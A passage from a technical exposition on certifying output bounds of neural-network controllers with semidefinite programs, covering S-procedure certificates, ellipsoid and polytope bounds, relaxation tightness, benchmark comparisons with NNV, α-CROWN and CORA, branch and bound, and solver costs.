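$$\tfrac13(x + 1)(2 - x) + \tfrac43\, y(x - y) + 2\Big(y - \tfrac23 x - \tfrac{17}{24}\Big) = -\tfrac43\Big(y - \tfrac{x}{2} - \tfrac34\Big)^2 .$$

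The SDP can include both descriptions. The triangle's upper line is a linear inequality, and the constant entry in $v$ allows it to be added with its own multiplier.

### Several directions give a polytope

A controller with several outputs needs limits in more than one direction. One chooses directions $c_1, \dots, c_m$ and minimises the bound $d_i$ for each. The half-spaces $c_i^\top u \le d_i$ intersect in a polytope that contains the output set. Each direction requires its own SDP and multipliers, since the constraints that matter in one direction may be useless in another. If the safe region is a polytope, the directions are the outward normals to its faces, and proving safety takes one certificate per face.

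The two-neuron network shows the effect of the directions if one treats $y_1$ and $y_2$ as separate outputs, say the commands to two motors. The true output set is the triangle with corners $(0,0)$, $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$, which has an area of 2. The lower limits $y_1 \ge 0$ and $y_2 \ge 0$ are already constraints of the ReLUs. For the upper limit on $y_1$, the identity

$$(1 - x_1^2) + (1 - x_2^2) + y_1(z_1 - y_1) + 2(y_1 - 2) = -\tfrac12(z_1 - y_1)^2 - \tfrac12(y_1 - 2)^2 - \tfrac12 z_2^2$$

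proves $y_1 \le 2$, and by symmetry $y_2 \le 2$.

These four certificates are exact, yet the square they enclose has an area of 4, twice the true value. It contains the point $(2, 2)$, where both motors run at full power, because none of the four certificates bounds the sum of the two coordinates. Adding the direction $(1,1)$ with the bound 2.414 cuts off this corner and reduces the area to 2.74, and the tighter bound of 2.309 reduces it to 2.57. A polytope can be loose because its certificates are inexact or because it lacks directions, and tighter constraints on the neurons help only with the first problem.

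### One ellipsoid instead of many half-spaces

Enclosing the output set in an ellipsoid does not require choosing directions. Let the ellipsoid be the set of all $u$ with $\|Ru + r\|_2 \le 1$, where the positive definite matrix $R$ and the vector $r$ are unknown. Its volume is proportional to $1/\det R$, so the smallest ellipsoid minimises $-\log\det R$, which is convex in $R$.

The claim is now quadratic in $u$, with

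$$S = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & R^2 & Rr \\ 0 & r^\top R & r^\top r - 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The unknowns $R$ and $r$ appear in products with each other, so the condition is no longer an LMI. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming*, restore linearity with a Schur complement, a standard device that trades a product for a larger matrix. The vector inside the norm is affine in the unknowns:

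$$R f(x) + r = F^\top v, \qquad F^\top = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & \cdots & 0 & R W^\ell & R b^\ell + r \end{bmatrix}.$$

If $e$ is the vector that selects the constant entry of $v$, then $M_{\rm out}(S) = FF^\top - ee^\top$. The original condition is equivalent to the LMI

$$\begin{bmatrix} M_{\rm in}(P) + M_{\rm mid}(Q) - ee^\top & F \\ F^\top & -I \end{bmatrix} \preceq 0 .$$

At $(v, w)$, the quadratic form of the larger matrix equals that of the upper left block at $v$ plus $2w^\top F^\top v - w^\top w$. For a given $v$, it is largest at $w = F^\top v$, where the additional terms equal $v^\top FF^\top v$. The larger matrix is therefore negative semidefinite exactly when the original sum is.

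An ellipsoid can need stronger constraints than a half-space does. Consider again one ReLU with $|x| \le 1$. In one dimension, an ellipsoid is an interval, and the true output set is the interval from 0 to 1. Two half-spaces certify it exactly. But the best ellipsoid from the box and single-neuron constraints is the interval from −1 to 1, with the certificate

$$(1 - x^2) + 2y(x - y) + (y^2 - 1) = -(x - y)^2 .$$

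To see that no shorter interval works, average over the pairs $(x, y) = (1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$. All the constraints average to zero, which leaves $R^2 + r^2 - 1 \le 0$ and so a half-width $1/R$ of at least 1. The second pair violates $y \ge 0$, but this linear constraint only acts on the average. Adding the output bounds from interval propagation as the quadratic constraint $y(1 - y) \ge 0$ removes the problem. With the multiplier 4,

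$$4y(1 - y) + (2y - 1)^2 - 1 = 0$$

certifies the interval from 0 to 1. Anyone who computes output ellipsoids should therefore include these bounds, which cost almost nothing.

For networks with several layers, Fazlyab and colleagues also describe a layer-by-layer version, in which the output ellipsoid of one layer becomes the input ellipsoid of the next. It requires that no layer be wider than the one before and that the weight matrices have full rank, so that no ellipsoid becomes flat. If either condition fails, the stacked form above applies. The layer-by-layer version solves smaller problems, but each new ellipsoid discards how a layer's outputs depend on the original measurement.

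Ellipsoids also extend the method to sensor noise without a hard bound. Gaussian noise can take any value, so no bounded disturbance set contains it. One can instead choose an ellipsoid that contains the measurement with probability at least $p$:

$$\{x : (x - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu) \le \rho\},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean and $\Sigma$ the covariance. For two Gaussian inputs and $p = 0.95$, the value is $\rho = 5.99$. If only the mean and covariance are known, Chebyshev's inequality gives $\rho = n_x/(1-p) = 40$, which makes the ellipse about 2.6 times as long in every direction. Whatever output set the LMI certifies for this ellipsoid then contains the control action with probability at least $p$, because the action can only leave it if the measurement leaves the ellipsoid. Fazlyab and colleagues computed such 95 percent ellipsoids for random networks with two inputs, two outputs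 and one layer of 10, 30 or 50 neurons.

### One quadratic constraint for the whole network

The middle part of the LMI does not depend on the disturbance set or the claim, so one can use it to describe the network once and for all. Fazlyab and colleagues point out that the proof also yields a quadratic constraint on the network's entire input-output map. If a symmetric matrix $Q_f$ satisfies

$$M_{\rm mid}(Q) \preceq M_{\rm out}(Q_f)$$

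for some valid $Q$, then

$$(E_{\rm out} v)^\top Q_f\,(E_{\rm out} v) = v^\top M_{\rm out}(Q_f)\, v \ \ge\ v^\top M_{\rm mid}(Q)\, v \ \ge\ 0 \quad \text{for every } x .$$

Since $E_{\rm out} v = (x, f(x), 1)$ contains no hidden neurons, this constraint relates only the measurement and the action. The inequality holds for all real inputs if the constraints in $Q$ do. If $Q$ relies on pre-activation bounds, the inequality holds only for inputs where those bounds are valid.

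For the two-neuron network, give each $y_i(z_i - y_i)$ the multiplier 2. Their sum is

$$2x_1 u + 2x_2 t - u^2 - t^2 = \big(x_2^2 + 2x_1 u - u^2\big) - (x_2 - t)^2 .$$

The left-hand side is zero for the real network, and dropping the square can only increase the right-hand side. Every input therefore satisfies

$$x_2^2 + 2x_1 u - u^2 \ge 0, \qquad \text{and hence} \qquad u \le x_1 + \sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2}\,.$$

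The exact formula was $u = x_1 + \max(|x_1|, |x_2|)$. The quadratic constraint replaces the maximum with the Euclidean length of the vector, which accounts for the whole gap between 2 and $1 + \sqrt2$. The maximum and the Euclidean length are equal when one of the inputs is zero and differ most, relative to their size, when $|x_1| = |x_2|$, as at the corners of the box.

The same constraint works for other disturbance sets without a new search for $Q$. For a sensor error of at most $\epsilon$ around zero in each input, the bound is $u \le (1 + \sqrt2)\,\epsilon$. If the error lies in the disc $x_1^2 + x_2^2 \le 1$, the bound is 2, which is exact because the network returns 2 at $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$.

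A constraint of this kind can replace the network in the analysis of a feedback loop, where the plant's equations contain $x$ and $u$ but no hidden neurons. The matrices in this analysis stay small however many neurons the controller has. However, $Q_f$ fixes the neurons' multipliers in advance, while keeping the neurons in the LMI lets the solver choose new multipliers for each claim.

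## How tight the bounds are compared with other methods

A certified bound can lie above the true maximum for three reasons. The certificate may leave out constraints that every real evaluation of the network satisfies, such as those between two neurons. The pre-activation bounds may be too wide. The S-procedure uses only a weighted sum of the constraints, so violations can cancel out.

In the two-neuron network with a true maximum of 2, interval propagation gives exact pre-activation bounds, so they don't contribute to the gap. The product constraint closes part of the gap, but the rest remains even with all pairwise products of the two ReLUs. In deeper networks, the pre-activation bounds matter a lot. Raghunathan and colleagues certified handwritten-digit classifiers with an SDP that used interval bounds on the hidden neurons, and for a network with three hidden layers it failed to certify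 18 percent of 1,000 test images. They report that an SDP without those bounds leaves more than 90 percent uncertified.

### The matrix relaxation and its dual

For a single ReLU with input $x$ and output $y$, the products of any two entries of $v = (x, y, 1)$ form the matrix

$$vv^\top = \begin{bmatrix} x^2 & xy & x \\ xy & y^2 & y \\ x & y & 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The constraint $y(x - y) = 0$ is quadratic in $x$ and $y$ but linear in the entries of $vv^\top$, because it only requires the entry $xy$ to equal the entry $y^2$. The relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues can therefore replace $vv^\top$ with an unknown positive semidefinite matrix $G$ under linear conditions. Such a $G$, with a 1 in the corner, has the form $vv^\top$ exactly when it has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. The relaxation drops this rank condition, the only condition that is not convex.

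The duality between this SDP and the search for multipliers takes only a few lines to show. Write $\langle M, G\rangle$ for the sum of the products of matching entries, which equals $v^\top M v$ when $G = vv^\top$. Let $C$ be the matrix with $v^\top C v = 2c^\top f(x)$, and let $E$ have a single 1 in the position of the constant. The DeepSDP inequality for the limit $d$ is then

$$M_{\rm in}(P) + M_{\rm mid}(Q) + C - 2d\,E \preceq 0 .$$

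The product $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ of a negative semidefinite and a positive semidefinite matrix is never positive. Every matrix $G$ in the relaxation therefore satisfies

$$\langle M_{\rm in}(P), G\rangle + \langle M_{\rm mid}(Q), G\rangle + \langle C, G\rangle - 2d \le 0 .$$

The first two terms are nonnegative because $G$ meets the constraints, so $\tfrac12\langle C, G\rangle \le d$. Therefore, no matrix that meets the constraints can give an output above a certified limit.

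The smallest certified limit also equals the largest output over the matrices. A standard duality theorem guarantees this if some multipliers satisfy the LMI strictly, with all eigenvalues below zero. Such multipliers always exist for a ReLU network on a box, because we can give the neurons in each layer much smaller multipliers than those in the layer before and make $d$ large. The two programs therefore give the same bound when they use the same constraints. If DeepSDP and the matrix relaxation disagree on a network, either their constraints differ or the solver introduced numerical error.

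### A gap that grows with the number of inputs

Raghunathan and colleagues also prove that the advantage over the triangle relaxation can become arbitrarily large. They consider a network with $n_x$ inputs between −1 and 1, one hidden layer of $m$ ReLUs without biases, and random weights of 1 or −1. The network's output is the sum of the hidden neurons' outputs.

Each pre-activation ranges from $-n_x$ to $n_x$. At $x = 0$, every neuron outputs zero, but the triangle allows each an output as large as $n_x/2$. The linear program's bound is therefore at least $m n_x/2$.

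The quadratic constraints limit the neurons jointly. Adding up $y_i^2 = y_i z_i$ over all neurons gives

$$\|y\|^2 = y^\top W x \le \|W\|\,\|x\|\,\|y\|, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \|y\| \le \|W\|\sqrt{n_x},$$

where $\|W\|$ is the largest factor by which $W$ can lengthen a vector. The sum of the $m$ outputs is at most $\sqrt{m}\,\|y\|$. For a random sign matrix, $\|W\|$ is almost certainly no larger than a constant times $\sqrt{m} + \sqrt{n_x}$. The semidefinite bound thus grows at most like $m\sqrt{n_x} + n_x\sqrt{m}$. With as many neurons as inputs, the linear bound grows like $n_x^2$ and the semidefinite one like $n_x^{1.5}$.

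The true maximum also grows at the slower rate. For a typical input with entries ±1, each pre-activation is about $\sqrt{n_x}$ in size, so the outputs sum to order $m\sqrt{n_x}$. Choosing each input's sign to match the sign of the sum of its weights gives a total of order $n_x\sqrt{m}$. The semidefinite bound is therefore too high by at most a constant factor in this family of networks.

### When the relaxation is exact

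Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, studies the related question of how far the input must move from its nominal value $\hat{x}$ before the output comes within a distance $\rho$ of a target $\hat{y}$. The semidefinite (SDP) relaxation gives a lower bound on how far the input must move. Zhang calls the relaxation tight if its optimal matrix is unique and has rank one. The matrix then describes a real input instead of an average over impossible cases.

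For a single ReLU, Zhang determines exactly when this happens. With the target 1, the relaxation is loose if and only if $\hat{x} \le 0$ and

$$\frac{1}{1 + |\hat{x}|} \le \rho < 1 .$$

When $\hat{x} = -1$, the output comes within $\rho$ of 1 once the input reaches $1 - \rho$, so the true distance is $2 - \rho$. For $\rho$ below 0.5, the SDP bound equals this distance. For $\rho$ between 0.5 and 1, solving Zhang's geometric form of the problem gives a bound of only $\sqrt{3(1 - \rho^2)}$. This bound is 1.039 at $\rho = 0.8$, where the true distance is 1.2, and 0.244 at $\rho = 0.99$, where the true distance is 1.01. The bound can therefore be very loose even for a single neuron.

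For one hidden layer $\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx)$, Zhang proves a sufficient condition. Let $\hat{y}_{\min}$ be the smallest entry of the target and let $\kappa = \|W\|^2\,\|(WW^\top)^{-1}\|_\infty$. The relaxation is tight if

$$\rho < \frac{\hat{y}_{\min}}{2(1 + \kappa)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \|W\hat{x} - \hat{y}\|_\infty < \frac{\hat{y}_{\min}^2}{2\rho\kappa} .$$

These conditions are restrictive. The inverse exists only if the layer has no more neurons than inputs. The bound on $\rho$ forces every neuron to be active at any input that reaches the target, so the network is linear on all such inputs.

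The two-neuron network meets them with $\kappa = 1$, $\hat{x} = (0, 0)$, $\hat{y} = (1, 1)$ and $\rho = 0.1$. The SDP bound then equals the exact distance, 0.929. For the sum of the same two neurons, the single-neuron constraints gave a bound of 2.414, while the exact value is 2. Whether the relaxation is exact therefore depends on the quantity being bounded as well as on the network.

Zhang finds that the relaxation is usually loose for networks with several layers, and explains this with the network $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x))$. It computes the same function as a single ReLU, but its SDP has an additional unknown for the second neuron. With $\hat{x} = -1$, a target of 1 and $\rho = 0.4$, the true distance is 1.6. The SDP for a single ReLU gives exactly this value as a lower bound, while the SDP for the two-layer network gives only $2\sqrt{1 - \rho^2} - \rho \approx 1.433$. Interval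 propagation would fix this case by showing that the second neuron never switches and can be removed. Unstable neurons in deeper layers cannot be removed this way.

Zhang also tested the relaxation on a convolutional network for handwritten digits, solving 1,000 instances for each setting of depth and target radius. The reported success rate was 100 percent for the first layer alone and 0 percent for two or more layers.

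A way to tighten the relaxation without splitting the problem is to allow more general multipliers. Newton and Papachristodoulou (2022), in *Sparse Polynomial Optimisation for Neural Network Verification*, treat the S-procedure as a special case of the Positivstellensatz, a theorem about systems of polynomial inequalities. If $g_i \ge 0$ are the inequalities and $h_j = 0$ the equations, they look for the smallest $d$ with

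$$d - c^\top f = \sigma_0 + \sum_i \sigma_i g_i + \sum_j t_j h_j + \sum_{i<j} \sigma_{ij}\, g_i g_j + \dots$$

The $\sigma$'s are sums of squares and the $t_j$ are arbitrary polynomials. The S-procedure uses constants for the $\sigma_i$ and $t_j$ and leaves out the products. Raising the degree never loosens the bound, but the matrices grow quickly. For the predictive-control network, raising the maximum monomial degree from one to two enlarges the matrix from 51×51 to 1,326×1,326, unless one exploits the layer structure, as Newton and Papachristodoulou do.

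### The 2019 comparison on random ReLU networks

Fazlyab and colleagues compared DeepSDP with exact mixed-integer programming, the matrix relaxation and a linear program. They generated 100 random networks for each depth, with ten inputs and one output, and let every input vary within 0.2 of 1. The table gives the average upper bound on the output and, in brackets, the average running time in seconds. They describe the linear program's running time as negligible.

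| Hidden layers | Exact | DeepSDP | Matrix relaxation | Linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 (0.04) | 1.12 (0.82) | 1.13 (0.55) | 1.81 |
| 2 | 2.04 (25.96) | 2.52 (8.26) | 2.74 (4.71) | 7.62 |
| 3 | – | 11.08 (34.18) | 12.21 (31.20) | 50.60 |
| 4 | – | 47.74 (78.95) | 54.15 (94.74) | 368.65 |
| 5 | – | 218.8 (164.63) | 266.3 (207.77) | 3004.9 |

With one hidden layer, DeepSDP's average bound is 5 percent above the exact maximum, but the exact method is about twenty times faster, so there is no reason to use an SDP. With two hidden layers, DeepSDP's average bound is 24 percent too high, the matrix relaxation's is 34 percent too high, and the linear program's is 3.7 times the exact maximum.

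Fazlyab and colleagues give no exact values for networks with three or more layers. The bounds rise steeply with depth, but the true maxima of these random networks may rise too, so the table does not show how loose any method is at five layers. The matrix relaxation's bound is 1 percent higher than DeepSDP's at one layer and 22 percent higher at five, where the linear program's bound is almost 14 times DeepSDP's. By the duality argument, DeepSDP's advantage over the matrix relaxation must come from its additional constraints. The constraints that link neurons in different layers are a likely cause, since Fazlyab and colleagues found them most useful in deep networks.

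### Newer tools on tanh networks

A comparison from 2026 uses $\tanh$ networks and stronger competitors. Khalife and colleagues put their nine fitted constraints for $\tanh$ into the DeepSDP inequality and compared the result with three tools:

- NNV propagates star sets, which are affine images of polytopes, and so preserves linear relations between neurons.
- CORA propagates zonotopes through the layers.
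- α-CROWN is a version of CROWN that adjusts the slopes of its linear bounds, the α's, by repeated optimisation steps.

The comparison used 100 random networks for each of 27 architectures, with 10, 20 or 40 inputs, 2, 4 or 6 hidden layers, and 16, 32 or 64 neurons per layer. Each network had two outputs, and all inputs ranged from −1 to 1. The table shows the percentage by which the certified output intervals were wider than those of the SDP with fitted constraints. A negative number means a narrower interval. "Generic SDP" is the same SDP with only the sector constraint and $1 - y^2 \ge 0$.

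| Inputs | Hidden layers | Neurons per layer | Generic SDP | NNV | α-CROWN | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 16 | +72.4 | +35.7 | −1.5 | +15.8 |
| 10 | 6 | 16 | +94.7 | +57.2 | −24.5 | +10.7 |
| 10 | 2 | 64 | +87.7 | +68.8 | +2.0 | +25.1 |
| 10 | 6 | 64 | +87.7 | +82.8 | +10.1 | +22.4 |
| 40 | 2 | 16 | +38.7 | +35.5 | +2.6 | +15.7 |
| 40 | 6 | 16 | +93.3 | +61.4 | −13.8 | +10.0 |
| 40 | 2 | 64 | +73.0 | +65.4 | +18.7 | +22.7 |
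| 40 | 6 | 64 | +84.4 | +87.6 | +24.8 | +29.1 |

The generic SDP differs only in the constraints it leaves out, so the comparison shows the effect of those constraints. Its intervals are 39 to 95 percent wider across the 27 architectures, and in most rows of the table they are the widest. A semidefinite program that describes the activation function poorly can therefore give wider intervals than methods that need much less computation.

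α-CROWN is the only tool that beats the fitted SDP anywhere. With 16 neurons per layer, its intervals are 7.9 percent narrower on average, and with ten inputs and six layers they are 24.5 percent narrower. With 64 neurons per layer, the SDP gives tighter bounds at every depth and input dimension, and α-CROWN's intervals are up to 26.6 percent wider. Khalife and colleagues relate this to the known loss of precision of linear relaxations in wide networks. The SDP's weakness on deep, narrow networks may have to do with its fixed description of $\tanh$: all neurons share the same nine constraints, while α-CROWN fits its lines to the range of each neuron.

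Khalife and colleagues tested their own method, and two of their choices limit what we can conclude from the results. They gave α-CROWN only 20 optimisation steps and did not let it split the problem. They also did not report exact output ranges, so we can use the percentages to rank the methods but not to tell how far each method's bounds are from the exact ranges.

The same study includes a trained controller for a fixed-wing aircraft, with 27 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 $\tanh$ neurons and four outputs. The disturbance set is the whole range of the normalised measurements, from −1 to 1, which is far larger than a typical sensor error. Khalife and colleagues bounded the outputs in 180 directions in each of two planes. On average, the SDP's bounds were 6.4 percent tighter than NNV's and 1.2 percent tighter than α-CROWN's, but the SDP took about eight times as long to run as α-CROWN.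 The advantage over α-CROWN was larger on random networks of a similar shape. With 40 inputs and two layers of 64 neurons, α-CROWN's intervals were 18.7 percent wider than the SDP's. One controller is not enough to show whether training generally shrinks the difference, but an engineer may see a smaller gain than the one measured on random networks.

### The collision-avoidance networks

The differences are much larger on the trained ReLU networks of ACAS Xu. The table compares average interval widths for the input region of property $\phi_1$. The SDP is the tightest version from the earlier comparison, the one with blocks of linked neurons and polytope propagation.

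| Output | SDP | NNV | α-CROWN | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.1 | 332.0 | 373.3 | 5241.5 |
| 2 | 75.5 | 255.9 | 288.4 | 4454.8 |
| 3 | 77.4 | 268.4 | 302.5 | 4657.4 |
| 4 | 89.2 | 308.2 | 347.2 | 4963.8 |
| 5 | 87.0 | 305.5 | 344.1 | 4799.3 |

α-CROWN's intervals are about four times as wide as the SDP's, and CORA's more than fifty times. Some of this comes from the pre-activation bounds. When Khalife and colleagues gave α-CROWN the neuron bounds from their polytope propagation, its output intervals shrank by about 33 percent. For the first output, that would bring the width down to roughly 250. The simplest SDP, with single-neuron constraints and plain interval bounds, already reached 182.2. So most of α-CROWN's disadvantage on these networks seems to come from its linear description of the neurons and not from poor pre-activation bounds.

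### Bringing the coupling into bound propagation

A linear bound can also account for several neurons at once. Suppose that the pre-activations of $n$ ReLUs satisfy $\|z\|_2 \le r$. Each of them lies between $-r$ and $r$, so the triangle relaxation gives

$$\sum_i y_i \le \tfrac12 \sum_i z_i + \tfrac12\, n r .$$

But $y_i = \tfrac12(z_i + |z_i|)$, and the sum of the $|z_i|$ is at most $\sqrt{n}\,\|z\|_2$. Hence

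$$\sum_i y_i \le \tfrac12 \sum_i z_i + \tfrac12 \sqrt{n}\, r .$$

The constant is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, and the bound is still linear in $z$, so a backward pass can use it. In the two-neuron network, $\|z\|_2 = \sqrt2\,\|x\|_2 \le 2$ on the box, and the bound becomes $u \le x_1 + \sqrt2 \le 2.414$. DeepSDP gives the same value with single-neuron constraints, but this bound doesn't need an SDP solver.

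SDP-CROWN (2025) builds on this idea by deriving linear bounds for a whole layer from a semidefinite relaxation and using them in α-CROWN's bound propagation. The gain depends on the set of possible pre-activations $z$. If they can fill the whole box $|z_i| \le r$, then $\|z\|_2$ can reach $\sqrt{n}\,r$, and the joint bound is no tighter than the triangle relaxation.

### Splitting the problem

All the bounds so far come from a single pass over the full disturbance set. Branch and bound instead applies a bounding method repeatedly. It first tries to prove the claim on the whole set. If this fails, it splits the set into parts and tries each one separately, splitting further where necessary. The search ends when it has proved the claim on every part or found a test input that violates it. Smaller parts have narrower pre-activation ranges and fewer unstable neurons, so even a crude bounding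 method becomes accurate after enough splits.

For ReLU networks, one can split on the neurons' modes instead of the inputs. The neuron is active ($z \ge 0$) in one branch and inactive ($z \le 0$) in the other. Splitting on both neurons of the small network gives four branches:

| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Output | Largest value on the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | $2x_1$ | 2 |
| active | inactive | $x_1 + x_2$ | 2 |
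| inactive | active | $x_1 - x_2$ | 2 |
| inactive | inactive | 0 | 0 |

Four elementary linear bounds prove the exact maximum of 2, while the SDP with all pairwise products of the ReLUs gives an upper bound of 2.309. But splitting on the first neuron alone does not improve the triangle relaxation's bound of 3. In the active branch, $u = x_1 + x_2 + y_2$ with $y_2 \le \tfrac12(x_1 - x_2) + 1$, which still allows $u = 3$ at $x_1 = x_2 = 1$.

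The complete verifier α,β-CROWN combines this kind of splitting with fast bound propagation. The β's are multipliers for the conditions $z \ge 0$ and $z \le 0$ that define a branch, and they play the same role as the multipliers in the S-procedure. Once every neuron's mode is fixed, the network is affine and the relaxation is exact. In contrast, running the solver longer on a single SDP does not tighten its optimum. The drawback of splitting is that the number of branches can double with every unstable neuron. Khalife and colleagues acknowledge that complete verifiers can find tighter or even exact output sets given enough time. They used α,β-CROWN to check their bounds for the aircraft controller independently.

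An SDP can also serve as the bounding method inside such a search. Khalife and colleagues verified three ACAS Xu properties on all the networks those properties apply to. Property $\phi_1$ only limits the first output. Properties $\phi_3$ and $\phi_4$ require that the first of the five outputs is never strictly the smallest, so at least one of the differences $u_2 - u_1, \dots, u_5 - u_1$ must be zero or negative at every input in the given region.

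It would be enough to prove that one particular difference is nonpositive on the entire region, but a different output may be the smallest in different places. A single LMI can cover this case if it uses a weighted claim:

$$\sum_{i=2}^{5} \lambda_i\,(u_i - u_1) \le 0, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \ \text{not all zero} .$$

If all four differences were positive at some input, the sum would be positive there too. A proof of the weighted claim therefore shows that, at every input, at least one difference is nonpositive, but not which one. The solver chooses the $\lambda_i$ together with the other multipliers, and the condition remains linear because the claim contains no unknown limit $d$.

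Where the LMI had no solution on the full input region, Khalife and colleagues split the region recursively until it had one on every part. The time-consuming polytope propagation only needs to run once, since pre-activation bounds for the full region remain valid on each part. They do not report how many parts the proofs required, so their results do not show whether tighter SDP bounds reduce the number of splits enough to offset the longer time per part.

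## What the computation costs and whether its answer can be trusted

The amount of computation needed for a certificate depends on the size of the matrix in the LMI, the number of multipliers and the number of SDPs to solve. The matrix has $N = n_x + n + 1$ rows, where $n_x$ is the number of inputs and $n$ is the number of hidden neurons. $N$ is 156 for the aircraft controller, which has 27 inputs and 128 neurons, and 425 for the largest random networks in the $\tanh$ comparison, which have 40 inputs and six layers of 64 neurons.

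The number of multipliers $m$ grows linearly with the number of neurons if each constraint involves a single neuron. In the largest $\tanh$ networks, nine fitted constraints per neuron and one constraint per input give 3,496 multipliers. The generic description, with two constraints per neuron, gives 808. A slope constraint for every pair of neurons would add 73,536.

Each output direction requires a separate SDP. Bounding five outputs above and below takes ten SDPs, and computing the polytopes for the aircraft controller took 360. The SDPs are independent, so a computer can solve them in parallel.

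*Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (Boyer, Rambour and colleagues, 2026) replaces the separate SDPs with a single one when only the worst direction matters. The paper certifies image classifiers, in which the score of the correct class must be at least as high as every other score. The same idea works for a safe region with faces $c_i^\top u \le d_i$. The combined SDP adds an unknown $\beta_i$ per face, requires that one of them be 1 and the others 0, and maximises $\sum_i \beta_i (c_i^\top u - d_i)$. If the certified maximum is at most zero, the action satisfies all the faces. With the same constraints on the neurons, the combined SDP cannot be tighter than the separate ones, because any matrix feasible for one face stays feasible after setting that face's $\beta_i$ to 1. Boyer and colleagues add further inequalities to limit the loss of tightness.

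### Why interior-point solvers slow down

An interior-point solver improves the multipliers step by step while keeping all eigenvalues of the matrix strictly on the allowed side. At each step it solves a linear system with $m$ equations for the changes in the $m$ multipliers. Setting up this system requires products of $N \times N$ matrices, and solving it takes on the order of $m^3$ operations. Zheng, Fantuzzi and Papachristodoulou (2021), in *Chordal and factor-width decompositions for scalable semidefinite and polynomial optimization*, give the cost of one iteration, up to constant factors, as

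$$\text{time: } N^3 m + N^2 m^2 + m^3, \qquad \text{memory: } N^2 + m^2 .$$

If the number of neurons doubles, $N$ and $m$ both roughly double, and the first two terms grow 16-fold. If the certificate links all pairs of neurons, $m$ grows like $N^2$, and doubling the number of neurons multiplies the largest terms by 64. According to Zheng and colleagues, most general-purpose solvers fail on a regular computer once $N$ exceeds a few hundred and $m$ exceeds a few thousand.

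### Running times in 2026

Khalife and colleagues measured the following average times, in seconds, on the random $\tanh$ networks. All times cover both the upper and lower bounds.

| Inputs | Hidden layers | Neurons per layer | $N$ | SDP, fitted | SDP, generic | NNV | α-CROWN | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 16 | 43 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 3.35 | 0.013 |
| 10 | 6 | 16 | 107 | 3.66 | 0.65 | 1.24 | 23.16 | 0.026 |
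| 10 | 2 | 64 | 139 | 10.82 | 1.28 | 1.38 | 4.03 | 0.032 |
| 10 | 6 | 64 | 395 | 300.8 | 14.6 | 18.1 | 22.6 | 0.108 |
| 40 | 2 | 16 | 73 | 1.65 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 3.80 | 0.012 |
| 40 | 6 | 16 | 137 | 6.29 | 0.84 | 1.55 | 22.44 | 0.028 |
| 40 | 2 | 64 | 169 | 17.67 | 2.55 | 1.79 | 3.29 | 0.040 |
| 40 | 6 | 64 | 425 | 378.0 | 17.6 | 22.3 | 21.7 | 0.123 |

α-CROWN ran on a cloud service with a graphics processor and the other tools on a desktop computer, so its times are not directly comparable. Its running time depends mainly on depth, while the SDP's depends on the total number of neurons. For networks with two layers of 16 neurons, the SDP takes less than two seconds, and cost is no reason to avoid it.

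On the largest networks, the fitted constraints take 21 times as long as the generic ones. They use 4.3 times as many multipliers, so the $N^2 m^2$ term alone would predict a factor of about 19.

On the ACAS Xu networks, the solver took an average of 8.3 seconds per output bound with single-neuron constraints and 239 seconds with blocks of linked neurons. Adding bounds from polytope propagation to the blocks raised the average to 258 seconds, excluding the propagation itself. At that rate, ten bounds for one network take about 43 minutes of solver time, compared with 5.9 seconds for NNV, 3.1 for α-CROWN and 0.16 for CORA. Khalife and colleagues consider this acceptable for safety-critical systems because the computation happens once, before deployment.

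The aircraft controller took 0.08 seconds per direction. A random network with 40 inputs and the same hidden layers took 17.67 seconds to compute the intervals of two outputs. This difference is much larger than one would expect from the additional inputs. Khalife and colleagues do not explain it, so times on random networks may poorly predict how long a trained controller will take.

### Splitting the matrix along the layers

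Most entries of the matrix in a deep network's LMI are zero because each single-neuron constraint contains only the neuron's output and its pre-activation, which depends only on the previous layer. So no constraint multiplies an output from the first layer by one from the third.

A chain of four layers shows how to use this. Let the measurement $x$ lie between −1 and 1 and pass through three ReLUs, $y_1 = \max(0, x)$, $y_2 = \max(0, y_1)$ and $y_3 = \max(0, y_2)$. The claim $y_3 \le 1$ has the certificate

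$$(1 - x^2) + 2y_1(x - y_1) + 2y_2(y_1 - y_2) + 2y_3(y_2 - y_3) + 2(y_3 - 1) \le 0 .$$

With $v = (x, y_1, y_2, y_3, 1)$, its matrix is

$$\begin{bmatrix} -1 & 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & -2 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & -2 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & -2 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 & -1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Each −2 on the diagonal belongs to a neuron that appears in two constraints, one with its predecessor and one with its successor. Giving half of it to each side splits the matrix into four overlapping copies of

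$$\begin{bmatrix} -1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{bmatrix},$$

one each for $(x, y_1)$, $(y_1, y_2)$, $(y_2, y_3)$ and $(y_3, 1)$. Each copy is negative semidefinite, so their sum is too. The left-hand side of the certificate is equal to

$$-(x - y_1)^2 - (y_1 - y_2)^2 - (y_2 - y_3)^2 - (y_3 - 1)^2 .$$

Any sum of negative semidefinite blocks is negative semidefinite. The converse, that every negative semidefinite matrix with the given zeros splits into such blocks, requires a condition on where the zeros are. The condition concerns a graph with one node per entry of $v$ and an edge wherever the matrix may have a nonzero entry. The graph is chordal if every cycle of four or more nodes has an edge between two nodes that are not neighbours on the cycle. A clique is a set of nodes that are all connected to one another. If the graph is chordal, a classical theorem guarantees that the matrix splits into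 negative semidefinite blocks, one per maximal clique.

Without a shortcut, the split can fail. The matrix

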